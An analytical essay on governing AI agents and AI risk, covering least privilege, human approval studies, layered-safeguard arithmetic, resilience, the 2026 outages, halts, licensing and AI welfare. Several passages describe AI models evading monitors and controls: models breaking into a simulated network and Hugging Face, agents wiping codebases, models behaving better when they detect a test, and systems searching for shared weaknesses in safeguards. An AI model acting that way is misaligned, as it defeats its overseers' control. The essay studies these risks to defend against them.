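In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor borrow from cybersecurity the principle of least privilege, giving each user or program only the access its task requires. An agent that handles invoices might be allowed to read them and draft payments but not send money. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, and designs that let people reverse the system's actions.

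In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) proposes rate limits. If a purchasing agent mistakenly orders a part thousands of times instead of once, a cap on orders per hour keeps the mistake from becoming a disaster. The supplier can impose the same cap on its customers' agents. Jackson also suggests logging each agent's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell what it did.

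A limit has to be outside the model's control. An agent told not to delete files may ignore or misread the instruction, but an agent without permission to delete files can't do it unless it finds a way around the block. For the same reason, the agent shouldn't decide which actions need a person's approval. CyberScoop reports that the Five Eyes guidance gives that decision to the system's designers, not the agent.

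The strictest limit is to keep AI out of a system altogether. In December 2025 nine agencies from seven countries, led by CISA in America and ASD's ACSC in Australia, published advice on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as dams, water treatment works and power stations. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because they can be unreliable and make up answers. A sceptic can accept those reasons without worrying about hidden aims.

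The agencies accept some uses of AI. Small predictive models already help detect faulty equipment, and a language model can analyse data from a plant without being able to control it. The agencies recommend sending this data out through a one-way channel, so that the AI system doesn't become a permanent route into the plant. They also advise operators to decide in advance how badly an AI system has to perform before the plant goes back to running without it.

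These limits create extra work. If an agent can't send payments, somebody else has to, and staff must update permissions as tasks change. Many companies still lack a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Jackson cites a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte in which only one in five companies already using AI said they had one.

### Whether human approval works

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and many companies promise to keep "a human in the loop". Experiments give good reason to doubt that a person asked to approve a machine's output will catch its mistakes.

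In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82% after a correct suggestion to below 50% after a wrong one.

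People also defer to wrong advice from other people. In a 2021 experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, 265 doctors diagnosed chest X-rays using advice from human experts, some of which the team said came from an AI system. Wrong advice made their diagnoses worse whether the team attributed it to a person or to an AI, so warning staff that "the computer can be wrong" probably won't solve the problem.

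A 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Most of these experiments involved single decisions and older systems, so the results may not apply to someone supervising a modern agent. But the pattern raises doubts about human approval as a long-term safeguard, since the person adds least where AI is strongest. A rule that a doctor must confirm every scan could even cause deaths if the doctor often overruled a more accurate system.

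Having a person approve every action also takes too long. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions a day. Checking each one for 30 seconds would take more than eight hours, and 30 seconds is rarely enough to understand a complicated action. If only 20 of the actions could do serious or irreversible harm, a person could spend five minutes on each of those and finish in under two hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a company that insists on approving every action will either turn its staff into a "rubber stamp" or lose to a less careful competitor. They prefer auditing, monitoring and systems that refer only risky or uncertain decisions to a person.

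Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that effective oversight requires a person who can recognise that something is wrong and has the power to change the outcome. If that person has the responsibility without the power, the organisation has someone to blame but only an illusion of control. Oversight depends on the person's skill and motivation, and also on the display, the time available and a clear division of duties.

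Gaube and colleagues also recommend spreading oversight over several people and timescales. When an AI tool looks for bleeding in brain scans, for example, a radiologist can correct the report on one patient. A senior colleague can audit many reports and notice patterns that don't show up in a single case, and a compliance officer can require the hospital to have the tool retrained. This offers some protection even when the radiologist is tired or too trusting.

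The approver also needs evidence that doesn't come from the AI system. A plant operator who sees only the system's summary can't tell a real emergency from an invented one. The guidance on operational technology suggests checking AI output against separate sensors or the operator's senses. It also warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run the equipment by hand, so they need regular practice.

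An organisation can measure how well its human approvers catch bad requests. Airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans and record how many the screeners notice. Similarly, a company could mix harmless but clearly wrong proposals into an AI agent's requests and count how many its staff reject. If the staff approved most of these proposals, the company would know not to count their approval as a safeguard.

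### The arithmetic of layers

Since no single safeguard is reliable, engineers combine several. Suppose a company uses an automatic monitor, restricted permissions and a human approver, and each misses 10% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Safeguards often share a weakness, however. The monitor may run on the same model as the agent and have the same blind spots, while the approver reads a summary that the agent wrote. Let c be the chance that something defeats every layer at once, m the share each layer misses otherwise, and n the number of layers. The share that gets through is then

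c + (1 − c) × mⁿ

With c = 2%, this comes to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%. Out of 10,000 dangerous actions, about 210 would get through instead of 10.

A fourth layer of the same quality would only reduce the figure from 2.10% to 2.01%, while halving the chance of a shared failure would reduce it to 1.1%. A company with several safeguards should therefore usually spend any additional money on making them less alike, for example by using a monitor from another developer or giving the approver a separate source of information.

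A weak layer also adds less protection than a diagram of the layers suggests. If the approver misses 80% of dangerous actions, the three layers let through 0.8% of them, up from the original 0.1%, even when the layers are fully independent. The least experienced radiologists went wrong roughly 80% of the time after a bad suggestion.

### The case for resilience

All these layers try to prevent harmful actions. Resilience limits the damage when prevention fails, and much of it is ordinary good practice. Jackson mentions AI agents that wiped companies' codebases. If a company had a recent backup that the agent couldn't reach, it would lose a day's work in such an accident instead of years. A bank customer who lets an agent manage one account can keep money in another that the agent can't reach.

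Resilience also helps wherever a threat comes from. A health agency that monitors hospitals and sewage for new diseases can detect an outbreak early whether it began with an animal, a laboratory accident or a terrorist who had help from a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords. A model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a thief, but a filter that blocks suspicious messages works whoever or whatever wrote them. They expect the same defences to help against a misaligned system, although they consider a catastrophe caused by misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

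Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups. They call three of them "no regret": protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press; building up knowledge and expertise; and practical measures such as early warning systems and defences against known risks. The fourth group includes releasing models openly and having several competing regulators. They support these policies cautiously but admit that they could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Open releases therefore aren't robust in the sense used here, even though their supporters count them as resilience policies.

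*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects their central premise but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that if AI is an exceptional technology, it is even more important not to slow down defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

Jackson makes an economic argument based on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". According to this theory, small failures in complex systems with tightly linked parts combine in ways nobody can foresee, so some accidents are inevitable. Adding fast, unpredictable agents to such systems should produce more accidents. A country should therefore try to maximise the net benefit of AI, after subtracting the damage from accidents, and not just to get the technology first.

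In Jackson's illustration, a country that gets advanced AI later but loses 5% less to accidents eventually overtakes the leader. How long this takes depends on the size of the losses, as some invented numbers show. Suppose AI brings each country 100 units a year and the leader loses 98 to accidents, so it gains 2 a year. The latecomer loses 93.1 and gains 6.9. If the leader started five years earlier, it is 10 units ahead, and the latecomer closes the gap in about two years. But if the leader loses only 20 units a year, it gains 80 a year to the latecomer's 81, and the same head start puts it 400 units ahead, which takes the latecomer 400 years to make up. Jackson's argument is strong only if accidents cancel out most of the benefits, and Jackson accepts that resilience matters less in milder scenarios. Even then, resilience is worthwhile if it prevents more damage than it costs.

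In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan explain why governments don't have more resilience despite its usefulness. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies and companies, while restricting access to models, the main rival approach, can take a single order from the executive. Schools, hospitals and small public bodies have the weakest defences and the least money to improve them. Jackson adds that businesses may hesitate to protect themselves if they expect someone else's carelessness on the same network to expose them anyway.

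### What the November 2026 outages showed

Making systems more resilient can itself cause damage, because it requires changing systems that already work. On 21 October 2026 the security company Wiz disclosed two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. The flaws had gone unnoticed for more than a decade, and Wiz found them with the help of AI tools. Wiz said one researcher had done in a week what would previously have taken a world-class team months.

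Website owners then had to choose between staying online with a known weakness and shutting down to install the repair. Claims Journal's *Critical PHP Flaws Spur Global Patch Effort, Temporary Shutdowns* (2026) reports that more than 30 British government services were still offline the next day and several Japanese banks suspended services. The internet company Cloudflare detected thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws ten hours before the announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, though nobody knew how many succeeded.

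A series of unplanned failures followed in November. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collects the organisations' explanations for them.

| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft 365, including email | In part, a hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer |
| 13 November | All flight departures in the United States, for more than four hours | A malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network |
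| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare | An internal update |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Patching after the PHP alert |

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that an attack had caused them, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. Only the NSA's outage has a stated connection to the PHP repairs. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after patching. Even that outage may not be linked to AI. Matishak (2026) wrote in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that it was still unknown whether a person or an AI had found the vulnerability.

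The outages are therefore weak evidence that AI is causing widespread computer failures, but good evidence that maintenance is dangerous when so much depends on a few systems. *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026) lists a disaster-recovery test among the causes of that week's failures. Goldstein, a former chief information officer of Chicago, used to let patches "bake in" by waiting for other users to discover whether they broke anything, but thinks organisations no longer have time for this. Microsoft alone fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in November.

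Faster attacks have weakened the case for delaying patches, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that installing a patch at once has a 2% chance of causing an outage with a loss of 50 units, for an expected loss of 1. Waiting a week lowers the chance to 0.5% and the expected loss to 0.25, a reduction of 0.75. If a successful attack would cause a loss of 200 units, waiting makes sense only if the chance of one during that week is below 0.375%. That was often a reasonable assumption when attackers needed weeks to exploit a new flaw, but it is a poor one when they start before the flaw is announced.

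Organisations can reduce both risks by installing an urgent patch on a few machines first, checking them within hours and keeping the old version ready to restore. They also need another way to do essential work while a system is down. The NSA seems to have had one when its network had problems for three days. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) cites two sources who said the outages did not hamper the agency's support for the president's trip to Asia.

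### Competition and far more capable systems

Companies may abandon limits on AI authority when they matter most. If one firm waits for human approval and its rival doesn't, the rival is faster and cheaper, and the careful firm may have to do the same or go out of business. People would then give AI systems power one permission at a time, without any system having to seize it.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that races to cut safety are an old problem and that regulation has often ended them, for example in meatpacking, steamboats and aviation. When every company has to meet the same standard, none gains by ignoring it. They also argue that safety has helped companies compete in self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They think the companies' approaches to safety caused these outcomes, but a handful of companies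 is little evidence for a general rule.

Narayanan and Kapoor also offer the counterexample of social media, where regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Limits on AI authority should hold up best where failures are easy to trace, as when an agent shuts down a power station. They are more likely to erode in management, hiring and finance, where thousands of firms could each give AI a little more authority and nobody could tell which decision caused the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor's analysis excludes military AI, where the pressure to remove human approval may be strongest.

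A sufficiently capable system might also get around its limits, and regulation can't solve that problem. Permissions are enforced by software, and AISI has already seen OpenAI's models break into a simulated network that had passed a security review. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a system will have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone gives it important ones. A robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly would never be put in charge of a factory. This works against clumsy systems, but good conduct in minor tasks is weaker evidence if a model behaves better when it detects a test. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and point out that defenders can examine a model's internals. So far, audits of models with planted behaviour suggest that this advantage is modest.

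The formula for layers shows how much this disagreement matters. If a system can search for weaknesses that its safeguards share, the chance of a joint failure might be 50% instead of 2%, and about half of its dangerous actions would get through. Someone who expects such systems soon has good reason to want stronger measures as well. The limits would still be worth keeping, because they would stop the other half and contain the ordinary mistakes that today's agents make.

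Some limits depend less on software than others. A cable that can physically carry data only out of a power station can't deliver a command to it, however good a system is at hacking. Similarly, a hacker or runaway agent can't erase a backup on a disconnected disk. A system would have to get a person to connect the disk or give the station an incoming link. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are wrong, the people with physical access become the weak point, and operators would need to require two of them to agree before either could make such a connection.

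## Proposals that depend on a contested belief

Limits on an AI system's authority work only while people can enforce them. Someone who expects AI systems to get past permissions, monitors and human approvers has reason to want something stronger, such as a halt to training the most powerful models. Other people want protections for AI systems themselves, or a ban on chatbots that pose as people. In their strong forms, these proposals fail the premise test because the argument for each depends on a belief that some people reject. That belief may be about what machines understand, how fast AI will improve, what the systems will aim at or how governments will behave.

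### Halting or capping training

*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that American lawmakers, including Senator Bernie Sanders, unveiled a bill on 23 September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry. Miotti (2026) argued the same day, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that a congresswoman asked how many more engineers and scientists at AI companies would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated those companies.

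The argument for a halt depends on four beliefs: that machines far more capable than people could arrive soon, that they might pursue aims nobody intended, that other safeguards would then fail, and that governments could make all the relevant developers stop. The *AI 2027* group holds the first three and wants an international agreement to make the fourth true. Narayanan and Kapoor reject all four. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they call superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that governments couldn't restrict powerful AI to a few developers for long, because the technical knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper.

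The consequences of a mistake depend on which belief is wrong. If progress is slow, or very capable systems turn out to be easy to control, a halt gives up useful products for no benefit. If governments can't enforce it, the careful developers stop while the others carry on. Several world leaders called for restraint at the United Nations in September. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but said the urgency required practical solutions.

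How much a sceptic would lose under a ban on superintelligence alone depends mostly on the limit officials use to enforce it. The ban looks less restrictive than a general halt, since it forbids nothing if such a machine is impossible. But officials would have to enforce it before one exists, so they would need to limit a stand-in, such as the computing power used in training. A low limit would stop ordinary models too.

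*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want AI developers to agree on limits to AI capability, with safeguards in place before each increase. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows.

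A moving cap depends less on beliefs about how fast AI will progress, because it would seldom restrict anyone if progress were slow. But it needs an agreed measure of how much smarter an AI system is than people, which is difficult because current systems have uneven abilities. They can prove famous conjectures, yet METR thought it unlikely that one of the strongest could fully automate AI research. An enforceable limit would therefore have to specify which tasks to measure.

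### Licences and limits on open weights

Licensing would require developers to get permission before they build or distribute certain models. The case for it depends on believing that some models will be too dangerous to release and that officials can recognise them in advance.

Recent proposals in Washington depend on this belief to different degrees. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, members of the House of Representatives proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Using that power against a model that has already attacked a company would respond to something everyone can observe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies. Blocking a model before anyone has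 used it requires a forecast, which people who disagree about AI will dispute. The draft would override state AI laws too, so it might remove reporting rules that people on every side have reason to support.

Open-weight models are a harder case. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Nobody could recall a published model, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon. A government that wants to prevent misuse therefore has to act before publication or control something else, such as the hardware.

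Narayanan and Kapoor think such restrictions would make society less safe. If only a few companies may offer powerful models, thousands of products will depend on the same ones, and a flaw in one model will expose every product that uses it. They compare this to the 2000s, when worms spread through computers that nearly all ran Microsoft Windows. Much safety research also needs deep access to the best models, which restrictions would limit to the employees of a few companies. Outsiders could lose the ability to do work like AuditBench, whose 56 models with planted behaviours all came from an open-weight model.

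Businesses make a commercial case for open models. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta joined more than 20 technology companies in opposing broad restrictions (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). In December, a software trade group said that open models lower the price of AI across industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). These companies stand to gain from open models, so their support is weak evidence that the models are safe. Rivalry with China is another argument for open models. A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*).

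Whether to release the weights depends on how much they add to what an attacker can already get, how soon another developer would publish something comparable, and whether attackers or defenders gain more. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that automated searches for software flaws tend to favour defenders. The PHP flaws of October 2026 are mixed evidence. AI tools helped defenders find them, but attackers were exploiting them hours before the announcement. The answer may also differ by field, because a software company can send out a fix within a day, while nobody can update human immune systems that quickly.

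Narayanan and Kapoor also object on principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say many scholars opposed California's AI safety bill because its justification was unconvincing to anyone who didn't share its unstated premises. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) writes that it is unclear under American law whether model weights count as speech, but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme.

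### Alignment as the main safeguard

Funding alignment research is much less controversial than relying on it. The research is useful to anyone who wants AI products to do what people intend, but relying on it means building systems that no other safeguard could contain and trusting that training has given them acceptable aims.

Relying on alignment alone would be a good plan only if two beliefs were true. The first is that controls outside the model will fail against superhuman systems, since otherwise developers could use those controls instead. The *AI 2027* group believes this, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny it. The second is that researchers can align such systems in time and verify that they have done so. In their joint essay in Asterisk, both groups expect AI systems to remain misaligned on the current trajectory, often in ways that evaluations miss, so neither would rely on alignment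 alone.

A society that relies on alignment will have neglected a simpler solution if outside controls turn out to work. If alignment fails, that society will have built the dangerous systems with nothing else to stop them. Faisal quotes Altman and Brockman as saying that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", however well aligned it is.

Whether models understand matters more for alignment training than for a halt. To follow an instruction in a new situation, a system has to work out what the person wanted, which is close to what Bender and Koller mean by recovering the intent behind an expression. Someone who thinks language models can't do this should doubt that training will ever align them reliably. Functional understanding would be enough, though. Researchers can test for it by checking whether a model does what people meant when that differs from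 what they literally said.

### Protections for AI systems

People can wrong an AI system only if its treatment matters for its own sake. In 2024 the philosophers Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have morally relevant agency, and that companies should prepare. Lin denies that current models are conscious.

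Asking models whether they have feelings cannot settle the dispute. A model trained on human writing can describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels any, and a model trained to deny having feelings will deny them either way.

Some precautions require so little that the dispute hardly matters. Since August 2025, Anthropic has let some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. Storing the weights of retired models would avoid destroying something that might matter, and incident investigators need the weights anyway.

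Strong protections for AI systems, such as a rule against switching off, retraining or deceiving them, would conflict with emergency shutdowns and with much of safety testing, in which people put models in invented situations and alter their internal states. Society would give up valuable safeguards without preventing any harm to the systems if they have no experiences. But if they do have experiences and people ignore them, companies could repeat the same harm across millions of copies. Multiplying even a small probability of experience by millions of copies can make the expected harm look enormous, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate that probability or to decide how much each copy would matter.

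### Chatbots that present themselves as persons

A rule requiring chatbots to disclose that they are programs does not depend on whether they have minds, since people on every side can agree that customers should know what they are talking to. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to give this notice where a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. Stronger limits would forbid chatbots from claiming to have feelings or acting as someone's friend or partner.

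One argument for strict limits on companion chatbots is that they deceive users by saying things they cannot mean. This argument depends on the belief that machines don't understand, or at least that they have no feelings. Another argument is that these products isolate people or encourage their delusions, which researchers can study without deciding whether the program understands or feels anything. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that the spread of AI companions and the harmful effects of flattery, such as "AI psychosis", surprised most observers. Telling users that they are talking to a program may not prevent such harm, since some of ELIZA's users became attached to it even though they knew it was a program.

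Evidence about harm won't settle every dispute. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares podcast interviews with Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot Replika, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Kuyda argues that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. Huberman doesn't dispute the measured reductions but considers human contact preferable. If companion chatbots relieve loneliness without displacing friends, a strict ban would take help away from lonely people, and its supporters would have to defend it by arguing that artificial company is worth less than human company.

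Strong limits can also conflict with concern for AI welfare. A law requiring developers to train models to deny having an inner life would please many critics of human-like chatbots, but it would make the models' statements about themselves even less useful as evidence of whether they have one. Legislators could avoid the conflict by instead forbidding companies to use a model's claims of feeling to keep customers talking or paying. That rule concerns what companies do, so people can support it whatever they believe about the models.

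### Which cruxes are about understanding

| Proposal | Where understanding or experience matters | What else it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Halt or cap on training | Hardly at all | Pace, aims, whether other safeguards hold, whether rivals comply |
| Licences and limits on open weights | Hardly at all | Added danger from misuse, attack versus defence, trust in officials |
| Alignment as the main safeguard | Whether a system can work out what people want | Whether outside controls fail, whether anyone can verify success |
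| Strong protections for AI systems | Whether a system has experiences or other morally important interests | How much the protections interfere with safety work |
| Strong limits on human-like chatbots | Whether a chatbot's claims of feeling are false | Effects on users, the value of artificial company |

The table mostly supports the idea that the case for the expensive proposals depends on pace, aims and politics. A halt and a licensing regime would cost more than rules for companion chatbots, but people can argue for or against them without a theory of meaning. Strong welfare protections are an exception. Giving systems a right not to be switched off or retrained could cost as much as a halt, and the case for it depends on what the systems experience.

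Beliefs about whether models understand could still matter indirectly, since people who think models are brittle often expect slower progress. Two studies of why people disagree about AI risk help show how large this effect is.

### What sceptical and worried forecasters disagreed about

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, in which subject specialists debated for four months with superforecasters, people with outstanding prediction records. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. Some readers suspected that the participants hadn't engaged with each other's arguments for long enough.

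For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament, where they had also stood out for good reasoning and a collaborative manner. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. The organisers began their search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Because the organisers picked people who disagreed, the results don't show how common either view is.

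The participants estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate accounted for little of even this small convergence. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI risk was getting more public and political attention. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the gap.

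The participants and organisers then looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. They chose 33 of about 250 ideas for quick forecasts and studied a few in more depth. The strongest crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that leading models could copy themselves autonomously, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The breach of Hugging Face showed that models can escape a test and attack real systems, but it doesn't by itself establish that they have all three abilities.

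To measure how much this crux would narrow the disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every worried participant. In the median pair, the sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and the worried participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. The expected gap after the question is settled is

q × G₁ + (1 − q) × G₀

where q is the pair's combined probability that METR will find the abilities, G₁ is the gap if it does and G₀ is the gap if it doesn't. With q = 22.2%, G₁ = 30.3 and G₀ = 19.2, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, a reduction of 1.0. Rosenberg and colleagues give a slightly larger reduction of 1.2 points, or about 5%, probably because they derived it from a logarithmic score. On either figure, some 95% of the disagreement would remain.

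If METR found the abilities, the pair would disagree more, because the worried participant's concern would rise a lot and the sceptic's hardly at all. The expected convergence comes from the case where years pass without such a finding and the worried participant becomes a little less worried.

Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't expect the answer to any question about the near future to change their estimate much, partly because of arithmetic. If they saw more than a 10% chance of later putting the risk at 1%, their estimate should already be above 0.1%, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%.

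The groups also cared about different evidence. Each group's most informative question was whether people it trusted would change their minds. The sceptics trusted superforecasters, and the worried participants trusted alignment researchers. The groups' other top-five questions didn't overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor found a similar difference with Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*. He treats recursive self-improvement as a crux, and they don't.

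The median forecasts show how this affects two of the proposals:

| Event by 2030 | Worried: risk if it happens | Worried: risk if not | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Sceptics: risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 9% | 22% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| Solution to alignment in principle | 2% | 24% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

These figures show why the worried group cares so much about events that would hardly affect the sceptics' forecasts. They don't measure what a pause would achieve. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants were describing the kind of world in which the event happens, and in a world with an agreed pause, people have probably taken the danger seriously in other ways too.

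Doubts about what AI will be able to do explain little of the gap between the two groups. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass people's cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The groups differed over how long it would take AI to become far more capable than people in every relevant domain, how often systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. None of these disagreements is about whether models have grounded understanding. However, the organisers didn't select participants for believing that language models understand nothing, so the study provides little evidence about what would change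 the minds of people who believe that.

The forecasts date from 2023, and some of the expectations behind them have proved wrong. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. The sceptics in the later project had said that AI solving novel mathematical problems would barely affect their estimate of the risk, so by their own account they have little reason to revise it. A critic could fairly reply that people who were wrong by ten years about the pace of progress should be less confident in a date like 2450.

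### What divides people in public debate

In a study first posted in 2025 and revised in September 2026, Koçak and colleagues examined public debate by using several language models to break interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and premises. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for contradictions between them, separately counting "root" disagreements that didn't follow from any other disagreement.

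| Type of premise | Share of premises in the existential-risk debate | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The remaining 4% or so of root disagreements are about definitions. If the argument about existential risk were mainly about what "understanding" or "intelligence" means, that share should be much larger. A typical pair is the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who is optimistic, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who is not. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

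In the debate about AI and human relationships, only about a quarter of the opposing arguments contradicted each other directly, compared with 82% in the existential-risk debate. Disputes over causes were still the largest source of root disagreement, at 42.3%, but disputes over values and definitions came up more often than their share of the premises would suggest. That excess could be due to chance, because there were only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions to compare.

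The method has weaknesses. Podcast guests aren't representative of the public, and the reasons they give may not be their real ones. About three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise that the language models had to supply. Two human coders checked the results for only thirty speakers. Doubts about machine understanding may also underlie some forecasts, such as the common optimistic argument that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Still, two very different methods gave the same result, that people who argue about catastrophe mostly disagree about what will happen and why.

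### Acting on a belief that others reject

A proposal that depends on a contested belief can still be right. How much the belief matters varies with the proposal's cost. Suppose, as an invented example, that a measure would halve the chance of an AI catastrophe that would cause a loss of 1,000 units. The measure is worth 0.6 units at the sceptics' final median of 0.12%, and 100 units at the worried group's 20%. Both groups should accept it if it costs less than 0.6 units and reject it if it costs more than 100, so it matters who is right only if the cost is between those figures.

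Some of the sceptics would pay more than the median figure implies. One wrote that for people like them "a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%.

But high stakes alone don't justify a measure, because it might make matters worse. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that concentrating AI in a few hands would increase the danger. If a licensing law had a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point and a 40% chance of raising it by two, it would raise the risk by 0.2 points on average. Supporters of a drastic measure therefore need to defend their belief about its effects as well as their belief about AI.

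Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust the probabilities, which vary by orders of magnitude because there are no similar past events or precise models to base them on. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk could be zero and research might show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. On this view, governments should pay for research before they restrict anyone.

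Waiting for proof is good advice if the proof comes before the danger, but a government that waits can't be sure it will. The astronomers knew they had seven years, whereas nobody knows the deadline for AI. Lifland and colleagues think the decisive systems may arrive in 2027.

The principle that governments shouldn't restrict freedom because of a contested belief is similarly incomplete, because it doesn't cover developers. A company that trains a very powerful model is also acting on the contested belief that it can control the result, and people who reject that belief can't opt out of the consequences. If restrictions need a justification that reasonable people can accept, a developer should also need one to expose everyone to a possible catastrophe.

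CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* suggests expressing the uncertainty as a range. Its example is a six-sided die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6, and a single number would hide the fact that most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what is on the unseen sides. If the chance of unintended aims had the same range, about 17% to 67%, it would include the 42% at which a halt became better than the modest package in the earlier example. Either ordering or refusing the halt would then require an assumption about which side of 42% the chance is on, much like guessing how many of the unseen sides have stars.

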